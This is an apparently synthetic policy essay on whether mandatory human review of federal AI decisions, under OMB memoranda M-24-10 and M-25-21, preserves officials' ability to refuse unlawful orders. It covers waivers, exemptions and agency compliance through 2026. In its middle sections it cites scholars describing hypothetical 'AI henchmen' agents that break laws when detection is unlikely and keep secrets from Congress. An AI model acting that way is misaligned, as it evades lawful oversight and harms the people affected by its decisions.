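# Mandatory human review of government AI decisions as a substitute for official refusal

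## What official refusal does, and what a required reviewer would have to preserve

Official refusal is the act of a public official who declines to carry out an order or decision because it is unlawful or wrong. It is an old and mostly informal check on government. Mandatory human review, which is newer, requires a person to oversee the result when an agency uses artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a benefit or stays in detention. Two White House memoranda, M-24-10 of 2024 and M-25-21, which replaced it in 2025, set such rules for US federal agencies, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets one for high-risk systems in Europe. The required reviewer often holds roughly the same position as an official who previously had the power to decide. Whether the reviewer can also refuse, as that official could, depends on conditions that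 the word "review" does not specify.

### Why an order needs people

A president's order changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Peterson (2026) points out in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that executives, legislatures and courts cannot watch every administrative act. They therefore depend on procedure (rules, records, review and chances to contest a decision) and just as much on the people who run it. The US executive branch has nearly three million of these people. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) recalls President Truman's forecast that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen.

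Courts also depend on these officials, because a judge can order an agency to act but the people who must carry out the order work for the executive. A review on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, summarises Nicholas Parrillo's history of what happens when agencies disobey court orders. Higher courts block nearly all penalties for contempt, and officials are deterred mostly by the shame of the finding, so an agency head who feels no shame is hard to deter from outside. In October 2026 a union asked a court to hold the leaders of the federal prison service in contempt for defying an injunction that required them to restore its contracts. According to *Union demands federal prison leaders be held in contempt* (Wagner, 2026), the director had reportedly told a meeting shortly before the injunction that he did not take directives from the court, saying "I take my orders from the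 president." The remaining check in such a case is the staff below the director, who may decline to go along.

An official's refusal can matter even when it fails. *The Saturday Night Massacre (C)*, a 1977 Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, covers a dispute over a federal appeals court's October 1973 order that President Nixon hand over recordings of his White House conversations. Nixon offered summaries instead, and when the special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, rejected them, Nixon told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire him. Richardson refused and resigned, as did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. Robert Bork, third in line, dismissed Cox the same evening. The two refusals barely delayed the firing, but they turned it into a public crisis. The impeachment process began ten days later, a new prosecutor took over the investigation, and in November a federal judge ruled the firing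 illegal.

A more contested recent case began in April 2025, when Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer, told a judge that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia by mistake. That evening, according to the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Erez Reuveni* (2025), he refused to file a brief that misrepresented the facts. The department suspended him the next day and fired him six days after that. He then told Congress that the department's leaders had planned to resist court orders. Senator Chuck Grassley's office disputes this in its *Majority Response to Summary of Reuveni Documents*, arguing that telling lawyers to avoid an adverse order is different from telling them to ignore one. Whichever account is right, Congress could debate the leaders' conduct because a lawyer who had refused to sign the brief told it what he had seen.

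Often no official refuses an unlawful order. *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (Gotbaum and O'Keefe, 2026) reports that after a court barred DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, from Social Security records in 2025, many of the agency's employees, afraid for their jobs, kept giving it access. The evidence that officials check unlawful orders consists of individual cases, which don't show how often this happens, and quiet compliance leaves fewer traces than a resignation does.

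### When software does the work

The argument that AI weakens this check starts with the reasons a human subordinate might refuse an order. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe (not the Sean O'Keefe who wrote with Gotbaum), Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), lists several. The law protects the job of someone who refuses to break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge someone who complied, and people have moral and political commitments of their own. An AI system has none of these reasons by default, and the three scholars expect agencies to optimise it for obedience unless a law requires otherwise. They add that such a system will not leak to the press or to Congress, because its builders will design it to keep secrets, and that it may finish acting before a court can step in.

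*Law-Following AI* (2025), which proposes building agents to refuse illegal instructions, uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and would obey the law only to keep that principal out of trouble. A henchman would obey most laws most of the time, but would break them when its principal stood to gain and detection was unlikely. A human subordinate's conscience would matter most in those cases.

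Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department attorney, extends the argument to the presidency. Under the "unitary executive" theory, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. Lawyers have fought over the theory for two centuries, but in his view the real limit was practical, since one person cannot direct millions. AI could remove that limit. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and staff would occasionally sample its decisions and ask the president to correct them. Agencies would then route memos and recommendations through the model, in effect giving the president an opinion on wetlands permits and organic labels. In a later conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein described officials who must consult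 this "oracle" before they may implement a policy. He also pointed to the individual rulings on benefits, immigration and taxes that make up, by his guess, 99 percent of what the executive branch does by volume. A model that scored every asylum application could let one president cut grants to zero and the next raise them to the maximum.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's preferences when they shift from week to week, or that the US government had the competence to build one within three to five years. Rozenshtein answered that the model only has to follow the president better than the present bureaucracy does, and that even a 10 percent gain in control would be a very big change.

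Official refusal becomes a weaker check whenever an unlawful decision needs the cooperation of fewer people, and AI does not have to be infallible to cause this. Schneier and Sanders (2025) make this point about welfare programmes in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*. An executive could turn these programmes against one group with a single change to a system's instructions, whereas many separate officials previously held that discretion. The process began before today's models. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) draws on research from 2002 that described civil servants ceding their discretion to IT systems.

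If only one person remains in the chain, it is likely to be the required reviewer. Rozenshtein lists a human "in the loop" as a possible remedy but warns that the requirement could become "mere rubber-stamping". The research agenda leaves open when such requirements work and what should supplement them.

### The democratic reply

Voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Goldsmith made this point to Rozenshtein, adding that presidents as different as Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt had wanted more control over their officials. An official who stalls a lawful programme, perhaps without announcing it, frustrates the people who voted for it. Shinar argues in *Dissenting from Within* that conscious resistance by officials is pervasive, ranging from open defiance to ordinary interpretation and priority-setting that hardly look like resistance. Attorney General Pam Bondi was addressing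 this kind of conduct when she told Justice Department lawyers in a February 2025 memo that their discretion did not let them put personal political views above "those that prevailed in the election". The New Republic's *The Attorney Who Refused to Help Trump Break the Law* quotes the memo with disapproval. Schneier and Sanders, who are critics of DOGE, grant that AI could in theory help new leaders carry out their voters' wishes quickly.

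Human discretion can also be unfair. An officer who shows mercy to one applicant may withhold it from the next because of an accent. Rozenshtein concedes that automated enforcement, by treating identical violations identically, might remove "the arbitrary disparities that plague human judgment". He answers the democratic objection partly by asking whether people would want the other party to have this power. He also argues that a balance between president, Congress and civil service reflects the public's will better than one office does. Goldsmith asked him what the danger would be if the AI had to obey the law and the president was elected. Rozenshtein replied that nobody is sure how to build such a system, or whether Congress would manage to require one.

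The democratic reply is strong against an official who blocks a policy out of dislike for it, but much weaker against one who refuses to break the law, because elected legislators made the law too. US law draws a similar line. Gotbaum and O'Keefe explain that it protects refusal of an unlawful order but not refusal over policy, and a tribunal has the final word on which is which, so officials must decide whether to refuse before they know whether they are protected. For orders that are lawful but seem badly wrong, the legal scholar Jennifer Nou has proposed a stricter test. According to a review on Jotwell, one of her prerequisites for legitimate disobedience is a breakdown of "reciprocal hierarchy", the arrangement in which subordinates obey and superiors at least listen to them. That condition is not met while political appointees still give objections a hearing.

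### Correcting a case, declining a case, refusing a policy

Much confusion about human review comes from using one word for different acts. Suppose a benefits office uses a system that flags people for overpayment. One reviewer corrects an error by clearing a flag after noticing that the income on the screen belongs to another woman with the same name. A second reviewer finds that the figures are right but declines to approve a cut because the office hasn't sent the notice that the statute requires first. A third comes to think that the formula itself has no basis in law and will not approve any cut that rests on it. She is refusing a policy, although she still reviews one file at a time.

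A reviewer overrides a system by setting aside its output in a single case. All three reviewers might use the same button to do this. An override can also make the outcome harsher, as when an officer detains someone the software would have released. Counts of overrides are therefore poor evidence for or against refusal.

Human-review rules mostly aim to correct errors. Article 14 of the EU Act provides for a person who can disregard or reverse a system's output in a particular situation. The US memoranda apply their safeguards to AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone. Both deal with outputs one at a time. A reviewer can fairly easily use such a power to reject an output that is unlawful in a particular case. But the drafters probably did not plan for a reviewer who rejects every output because the programme itself is unlawful, and a manager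 may well record those rejections as poor performance.

### Before the decision, or after it

A reviewer who acts before a decision takes effect can prevent harm, including harm to people who would never complain. An appeal comes afterwards, and the person affected has to start it, often while already living with the loss. Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, known as Robodebt, shows what can happen when an agency relies on appeals. As *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) recounts, the agency presumed the debts were correct and left recipients to disprove them. In practice, poor people could hardly challenge the notices. Ministers were insulated from the effects until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission. The paper also claims that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints long before. This is conjecture, but it is plausible because staff who had to raise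 each debt by hand would have seen the mistakes themselves.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about the same shift at higher speed. If an agency acts faster than a court can issue an injunction, the people it injures can only seek remedies afterward, which are harder to win against the federal government and may not repair the damage. Appeals still have strengths that internal review lacks, since an outside judge or tribunal does not answer to the agency's managers and can sometimes strike down a rule along with the decision that applied it. But an agency that offers an appeal and calls it human review has moved the work of finding errors from its own staff to the public.

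### Rubber stamps and automation bias

A rubber-stamp reviewer approves outputs without independent judgment, and so would approve wrong ones too. A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is doing this. Suppose a system produces 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 980 and a rubber-stamp reviewer would approve all 1,000. Their approval rates differ by only two percentage points, but the rubber-stamp reviewer leaves 20 people with wrong decisions. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which decisions were wrong and check whether the reviewer approved them.

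One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, describe research in which people trusted AI recommendations over human judgment even when they knew the AI might be wrong. Habit can also lead government officials to rely on AI. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* observes that civil servants may justify an action by pointing to an AI output, much as they have always pointed to procedure or precedent.

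Fear also leads reviewers to sign. The Social Security staff who kept DOGE's access open thought they would lose their jobs if they cut it off, and may have had no particular faith in anyone's judgment. Training and better screens might help a reviewer who trusts the machine too much, but they do little for one who has spotted the error and signs anyway.

### Five conditions for refusal

To be able to refuse, a reviewer needs information, time, authority, protection from reprisal, and a process that stops when the reviewer says no.

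A reviewer who sees only a risk score of eight out of ten has no basis for disagreeing with it. She also needs the facts that went into the score, some idea of how the system weighed them, and a source outside the system, such as the paper file or the person concerned. Reuveni could contradict his superiors because he had the evidence in the case. Refusing a policy requires information about many cases, since someone who sees one decision at a time may never learn that the same mistake affects ten thousand others.

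The time available for each review depends partly on caseload. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes and 24 seconds for each, without breaks. Rozenshtein imagines an extreme case in which a military system detects an intrusion at 3:47 in the morning and completes a counterattack about three minutes later. An officer who learns of it at 3:51 is too late to decide whether it should happen, even with full information and high rank.

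Authority means that the reviewer can set an output aside on her own signature, for legal as well as factual reasons. Rozenshtein's oracle scenario reverses this, because the official needs clearance from the machine. An office could create a milder version that is easy to miss by requiring a supervisor's approval when a reviewer disagrees with the system but not when she agrees. A busy reviewer may then agree to avoid the extra step.

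A reviewer's protection from reprisal depends heavily on their employment status. In July 2026, seven former employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency sued over their dismissals, which came after they signed a public declaration of dissent. They allege that the agency picked them because they had fewer civil service protections than others (Wagner, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, 2026). If that is right, an agency could weaken review by assigning it to staff on probation. The administration has also challenged the stronger protections, although a federal judge in October 2026 rejected its argument that they usurp presidential power (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026).

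A reviewer may have all of this and still change nothing if the decision goes ahead without her. Nixon got past two refusals in one evening, and it hurt him politically because everyone could see him do it. A case-management system can send a refused file to the next reviewer in a second, without anyone outside the office knowing. Some processes do not require a second reviewer, because a decision takes effect unless somebody objects before a deadline. A refusal works as a check only if the decision stays on hold until someone with the power to answer the objection has answered it.

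## What the US memoranda M-24-10 and M-25-21 require of human reviewers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out the president's policies for the internal running of the federal government, often instructs the heads of agencies by written memorandum. The Biden administration issued its memorandum on AI, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), under the number M-24-10. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Both require some human oversight of AI that seriously affects people, and M-25-21 keeps more of M-24-10 than the change of president might suggest. Neither has a clause on what a reviewer may do when she thinks the AI, or the programme behind it, is wrong.

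### Whom the memoranda bind

Agencies have to follow OMB memoranda, although these are neither statutes nor regulations. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call M-24-10 and M-25-21 "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into steps that an agency can take and OMB can check. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House. Congress had asked for such guidance in two statutes.

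One commenter on the draft of M-24-10 doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using AI that broke its rules. OMB's published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), cited those statutes and the office's long-standing authority over federal information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to tie agency budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit to this in advance. An agency that breaks the rules is therefore supposed to switch the system off, but it faces no automatic penalty if it doesn't. Friedler and Selbst conclude that the memoranda will be effective only if each administration is willing to enforce its own rules, helped by public attention and pressure from civil society.

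An OMB memorandum is a weak foundation for official refusal. Refusal matters most when the president or his appointees want the unlawful decision, but the duty to have a human reviewer comes from the president's own office. OMB can withdraw that duty as easily as it withdrew M-24-10. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have amended M-25-21.

M-25-21 covers the executive departments, the military departments, government corporations and the independent regulatory agencies. It does not cover state governments, so it does not require a state unemployment office to have a person oversee its software. According to a footnote in each memorandum, the text regulates the government's own conduct and gives members of the public no rights. If an agency stops someone's benefit without any human review, that person cannot win in court simply by showing that the agency ignored M-25-21. They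 would have to rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, the Administrative Procedure Act or the statute that created the benefit. OMB wrote in 2024 that its safeguards supplement such laws rather than replace them.

The memoranda do little for the reviewer's own legal position either. Both provide that agency officials keep the authorities they already have under other laws and policies. This helps an official whom a statute makes the decision-maker, because she keeps her power to refuse when her agency uses AI, but it does not help an employee who has no such power because their only job is to check outputs.

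### Which systems fall outside

The safeguards apply only where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects. M-24-10 defined "rights-impacting" AI as AI behind a decision about a specific person or entity that affected their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. A separate "safety-impacting" category covered dangers to life, infrastructure and the environment. M-25-21 merges most of these two categories into one, "high-impact" AI.

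OMB states in M-25-21 that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a reviewer does not exempt a system. But OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the result. This gives an agency a reason to describe its reviewer as the real decision-maker. If that description is accepted, the safeguards no longer apply, including the duty to train the reviewer, and no one has to check whether she ever disagrees with the AI. A similar question has come up in hiring, where OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, said AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category.

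OMB also made it easier for agencies to rebut the presumption that a listed use is covered. Under M-24-10, a use on the list counted as rights-impacting if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Only the agency's Chief AI Officer could decide otherwise, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. The list in M-25-21 covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. "An appropriate agency official" may decide that a use does not qualify and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees the reasoning on request. Agencies still have to publish a summary of each such decision, as far as law and policy allow.

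Several exclusions apply whatever the stakes for the person concerned. Both memoranda exclude AI in national security systems. In 2023, commenters warned that agencies might use this exclusion to shield law enforcement and immigration tools with only a slight security purpose. OMB replied that President Biden's executive order on AI required the exclusion, and that federal law limits which systems an agency may classify this way. Other presidential instructions govern these systems. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive that calls for agencies to deepen partnerships with AI companies and for the most advanced models to be better protected. Both memoranda also exempt the intelligence agencies from their safeguards, although OMB encourages them to comply.

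M-25-21 added an exemption for pilots. M-24-10 had encouraged agencies to finish testing with pilots and limited releases under strong safeguards, and its exemption for testing generally did not cover real-world use. M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is "of limited scale and duration" and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in or out. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. A pilot can therefore decide real people's claims before the duty of human oversight fully applies.

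Finally, software that follows only rules written by people is not AI under either memorandum, however many cases it decides. Even a simple statistical model counts as AI if it learns its weights from data. Friedler and Selbst give the example of a risk score for veterans' health care built on logistic regression. Commenters asked OMB to include automated decision systems in general, but OMB refused because such systems do not always use AI. Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, calculated many of its debts by averaging people's annual income with a fixed formula. A US agency could probably run the same scheme without triggering any of the review duties in M-25-21.

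### The clauses on human review

For systems that are covered, the two texts compare as follows.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Agency identifies decisions that the AI may not take without additional human oversight | Agency ensures oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Fail-safe | Where a person cannot step in immediately | Where practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
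| Operator training | Must deal with problems such as automation bias | Must cover interpreting outputs and managing risks |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Agency notifies the person | No equivalent |
| Human review on appeal | Where practicable, with other human oversight if no appeal is possible | "When appropriate" |
| Opt-out to a human | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |

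The oversight clause creates the required reviewer. In the 2024 version, OMB ordered agencies to identify which rights-impacting decisions needed "additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability", rather than to put a person over every one. A careful agency would have produced a list of things its software could not do alone, which staff could have cited to a manager, but a careless one could have produced an empty list. The 2025 version has no such list and requires suitable oversight for all high-impact uses. That is broader on its face, but "suitable" is undefined, so one agency could assign an examiner to every case, another could have a supervisor look at a sample each month, and both could argue that they had complied.

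A fail-safe is a default that limits the damage when nobody steps in. In 2024, OMB's M-24-10 required a fail-safe wherever immediate human intervention was impracticable for a decision on the agency's list. M-25-21, issued in 2025, drops that condition but lets an agency omit the fail-safe if adding one would be impracticable or would conflict with how the agency already works.

M-24-10 defined automation bias and required training to combat it. OMB removed both in 2025. An agency can still teach the subject as one of the "associated risks" that operators must manage, but it no longer has to. In both versions, the training must prepare operators to "interpret and act on" the output, but the requirement doesn't mention rejecting it.

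The loss of the notice requirement affects reviewers indirectly. M-24-10 required agencies to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and to explain how to contact the agency and any right to appeal. Agencies could delay this notice during an active investigation. A coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) urged OMB in March 2025 to keep the requirement, but OMB dropped it a month later. People who know that software flagged them can tell a reviewer what it got wrong. Without that knowledge, they may argue about the wrong thing, and the reviewer loses one of her few sources of information from outside the system.

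M-25-21 is firmer than M-24-10 on appeals in one respect. M-24-10 offered "timely human consideration and potential remedy, if appropriate". M-25-21 promises access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, although the qualifier "when appropriate" can weaken that promise considerably. Both allow an agency to use an existing appeals process. OMB removed the 2024 requirement that an agency unable to offer an appeal create some other form of human oversight.

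An opt-out let a person choose a human decision-maker at the start. Friedler and Selbst interpret the removal of both notice and opt-out as a move away from individual rights and towards managing risk across a whole system. They are more cautious about other cuts because the new memorandum has about 9,700 words, down from about 14,700, and it is often hard to tell whether OMB deleted a phrase to change policy or to save space. Much of the structure survived, and agencies must still test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it does not comply.

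"Human review" also appears in the monitoring clauses of both memoranda, where it means a periodic check of the whole system. M-24-10 required this check at least once a year. An agency could carry it out properly without anyone reviewing an individual's case.

### Waivers

Under both memoranda, an agency's Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of these requirements for a specific AI application, and OMB changed the waiver rules very little between the two. The officer must first assess the system's risks in context and find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to people's safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct the agency's critical work. The officer cannot delegate this power to subordinates. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid, and publish a summary of it as far as law and policy allow.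 OMB added the annual certification and public summaries to M-24-10 after commenters complained that the officers would have too much discretion.

The second ground is the more concerning one because human review is slow, and an agency with a backlog could easily call it an impediment. A waiver can remove the oversight duty altogether for one system without prior approval from OMB, and an officer may renew it any number of times.

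M-24-10 also let agencies ask OMB for one extension of up to a year beyond the December 2024 deadline. The Chief AI Officer could waive the opt-out if a human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency. M-25-21 includes neither provision, but they are less necessary because it dropped the opt-out and gave agencies a full year to comply. It also lowered the minimum rank of the Chief AI Officer at smaller agencies from GS-15 to GS-14 on the federal pay scale.

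Agencies also write their own AI policies. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security authorized its Chief AI Officer to waive any requirement in its directive, including the bans on certain uses.

### A benefits claim flagged as fraud

Suppose a federal agency pays a disability benefit and uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud. The model gives a high score to a woman who lives in a shelter and shares its postal address with 40 other claimants. The agency suspends payments on claims with high scores.

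The model learned from past cases, so it is AI under both texts, and both lists of presumed uses include detecting fraud against government services. If the score alone triggers the suspension, it is clearly a principal basis. If the score only sends her file to an investigator who starts afresh, the agency can argue that it is not. Under M-24-10, significantly influencing the outcome would have been enough, unless the Chief AI Officer had documented a finding to the contrary.

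Under M-24-10, the agency had to decide before the suspension took effect whether the model could suspend a benefit alone. If the agency decided it could not, an examiner whose training had mentioned automation bias would see the file. Under M-25-21, the agency needs suitable oversight, which the same examiner could provide. But the agency might also decide that a weekly check of 50 flagged files is suitable, and the woman's payments could then stop before anyone has read her file.

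The agency then writes to her about the suspension. In M-24-10, OMB gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision requiring notice, so the agency would have had to tell her that AI was involved, perhaps after a delay to protect an investigation. Today, benefits law or due process may still require a letter, but M-25-21 does not require the agency to mention the model in it.

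She could not have avoided the model under either memorandum. The opt-out in M-24-10 did not apply where an agency used AI solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. This exception is sensible because people who commit fraud would be the first to opt out, but it also covered honest people whom the software wrongly suspected, and they had a great deal to lose. Because of the word "solely", the exception would not have applied if the agency had also used the model to decide whether she was eligible in the first place.

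On appeal she explains about the shelter, and a human reviewer clears the flag. Both memoranda provide for this review, which corrects the error, although she may have gone weeks without money by then. Suppose the reviewer has already cleared nine other people from the same shelter and concludes that the model treats shared housing as evidence of fraud. The reviewer can clear this file too, but neither memorandum gives her a way to stop the model from flagging the next one. The agency must monitor the system and correct harmful effects, and M-24-10 told it to look for disparities between demographic groups. But the reviewer's findings reach the people who do this work only if the agency has set up a channel for them or she finds one herself.

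### Measured against the five conditions

Information is one of the five things a reviewer needs in order to refuse, and the memoranda provide a little of it. Training should help her interpret a score. M-24-10 also pointed to explanations that agencies might owe people, such as what data a decision relied on, and a reviewer could have used these too. M-25-21 asks agencies to develop ways to trace how a system works "where possible". But neither memorandum entitles her to the underlying file or to a count of how often the system has been wrong.

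Neither memorandum sets a minimum time per case. The only time standard is that human review must be "timely", which protects claimants from waiting. A manager could also cite this requirement to support a higher daily quota.

The reviewer's authority rests on the word "intervention". It most naturally means that she can change or stop an output, but an agency could read it more narrowly and let her send a query to her supervisor while the decision goes ahead. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit, naming the power to disregard or reverse an output. M-25-21 also doesn't mention reprisals, so it gives no added protection to a reviewer who often overrides the system.

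The reviewer also cannot halt a decision by objecting to it. A good fail-safe could partly solve this problem. If payments continued by default until a person approved the suspension, the woman in the shelter would keep her income if the reviewer refused to sign. An agency is free to design its system that way or to suspend payments first and review the decision later.

Under M-25-21, the official who accepts the risk of a high-impact AI system comes closest to having a power of refusal, though that official may never see a case. Before an agency deploys such a system, it must complete an impact assessment that includes "a signature from the individual accepting the risk". If nobody signs, the assessment is incomplete and the agency should not use the system. An official who believes that a fraud model has no legal basis could therefore refuse the policy itself by declining to sign. An independent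 reviewer inside the agency must also record any concerns, and the signing official must see them.

But that independent reviewer has no veto, and the agency can easily bypass the official's own refusal. OMB tells agencies to place the power to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to give it to the person accountable for the programme's results, who has good reasons to sign. If that person refuses, the memorandum does not prevent the agency from finding another official who will sign, or require it to record the first refusal.

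### The right to refuse an unlawful order

Reviewers therefore depend on general civil service law. Title 5 of the US Code forbids managers to punish most federal employees for refusing an order that would require them to violate a law, rule or regulation. Congress added the words "rule, or regulation" in 2017, after a federal appeals court interpreted "law" to mean statutes only.

This protects some reviewers well. For example, if a manager orders an examiner to approve a benefit cut before the agency has sent the notice the statute requires, she may refuse because signing would break the law. An examiner who thinks the whole formula is illegal takes a greater risk by refusing because, as Gotbaum and O'Keefe explain, a tribunal decides afterwards whether she was right.

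The protection may not apply at all when the output is lawful but mistaken. Suppose the benefits statute allows the agency to suspend payments on reasonable suspicion of fraud, and 41 claims from one address meet that standard. The reviewer has called the shelter and is sure the woman is honest. If the reviewer's manager tells her to approve the suspension anyway, he is ordering a bad decision that the law permits. Human review is supposed to catch this kind of error, but her refusal looks like a disagreement over judgment, which the protection does not cover.

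A protection that depends on refusing an order may also never apply to a reviewer who rejects an AI output, because the output is not an order and she has usually disobeyed nobody. Her manager can penalize her without giving an order, by marking her down for slow work or a high rate of disagreement. She would then have to prove that the bad rating was punishment for something the law protects.

She might be able to argue that M-25-21 is itself a "rule", so that an order to skip the required review is unlawful, since the memorandum binds her agency. But it is an internal instruction full of phrases such as "suitable" and "when appropriate", so it would be hard to show that a particular order violated it. She may do better by reporting the problem than by refusing. Federal law separately protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, gross mismanagement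 or an abuse of authority. A model that flags everyone in shared housing might meet that standard, though a single wrong flag rarely would.

### Schedule Policy/Career

All of these protections do less for an employee the agency can easily dismiss. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14171, which revived a first-term plan to move career officials who influence policy into a new federal job category, now called Schedule Policy/Career. OPM issued the final rule in February 2026. It had earlier estimated that about 50,000 posts would move, roughly 2 percent of the workforce, and the president decides which ones. People in these posts keep their career status but lose the usual procedures before a dismissal and the right to appeal it to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment cases.

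The change also affects the right to refuse. The statute that protects employees who disobey unlawful orders does not cover posts that the government has taken out of the competitive service because they involve policy-making, and the administration classifies Schedule Policy/Career posts this way. The president's order tells agencies to write equivalent protections into their own rules. An official who refuses an unlawful order would then have to seek protection from the agency that gave it, without the outside investigators and tribunal available to other employees.

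Most case reviewers are unlikely to be among the 50,000. An examiner who clears or confirms fraud flags applies policy rather than making it, though a broad view of who "influences" policy could include some of her supervisors. Officials who could refuse the whole system are more exposed, such as the lawyer who advises that a formula has no legal basis or the programme manager who signs to accept the risk. The examiner may keep her appeal rights while the people above her lose theirs, including those to whom she would take her ten cleared files from the shelter.

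## How US agencies applied the rules by 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies a year to prepare. By 3 April 2026, they had to either apply the minimum safeguards, including operator training, a fail-safe and a route of appeal, to every deployed high-impact use of AI or stop that use. Public records show few shutdowns. Some agencies put the safeguards in place, some missed the deadline, and several exempted systems by deciding that they were not high-impact after all. Agencies that decide this usually argue that the AI's output is not a principal basis for any decision, often citing a human reviewer as support.

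### The deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The Department of Labor said it had put all the safeguards in place and had paused or ended any use that fell short. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It also retired four others or moved them back to development, which exempted them.

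Other claims of compliance were less well supported. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory showed that it had retired a high-impact pilot. The department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

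In April, the Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Copilot Studio, from high-impact to not high-impact, so the safeguards no longer applied. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system, while its one remaining deployed high-impact use had yet to meet all the requirements. Energy may have been correcting an overcautious initial classification, since an office assistant that helps staff write emails does not decide anything about anyone's rights, but the department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

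The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services (HHS), Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) neither replied nor posted an updated inventory, although OMB had told agencies in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) to update theirs to reflect the deadline. DHS had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but that is a weak excuse. Agencies had been preparing for broadly similar safeguards since March 2024, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, pointed out.

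DHS published its updated AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had filled in most of the missing safeguard information, but some entries now contained less information than before. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the safeguards, although it had been operating since September 2025. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, though its January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

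ICE retired two high-impact AI uses. One screened job applicants' résumés. The other, the Hurricane Score, rated how likely people were to abscond while they waited outside detention for their immigration cases. ICE had used it since 2019. DHS did not comment, so it is unclear whether the deadline influenced either retirement.

### Why waivers are so rare

FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy's Chief AI Officer had excused a document-search tool from independent review. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. Waivers were also rare before the deadline. In December 2024, DHS (2024) reported that it had issued none for its deployed systems, though OMB had given five of them extra time. For *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), FedScoop read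 20 agency compliance plans the following autumn. Most described a procedure for granting waivers, but no agency confirmed that it had granted one.

The relative effort of the alternatives is a more likely explanation for this than agencies finding the safeguards easy to meet. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a new certification every year, while a finding that a listed use is not high-impact requires little more than a written notice to the Chief AI Officer. That finding also lifts every safeguard, not just those a waiver would name.

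### The 2025 inventory

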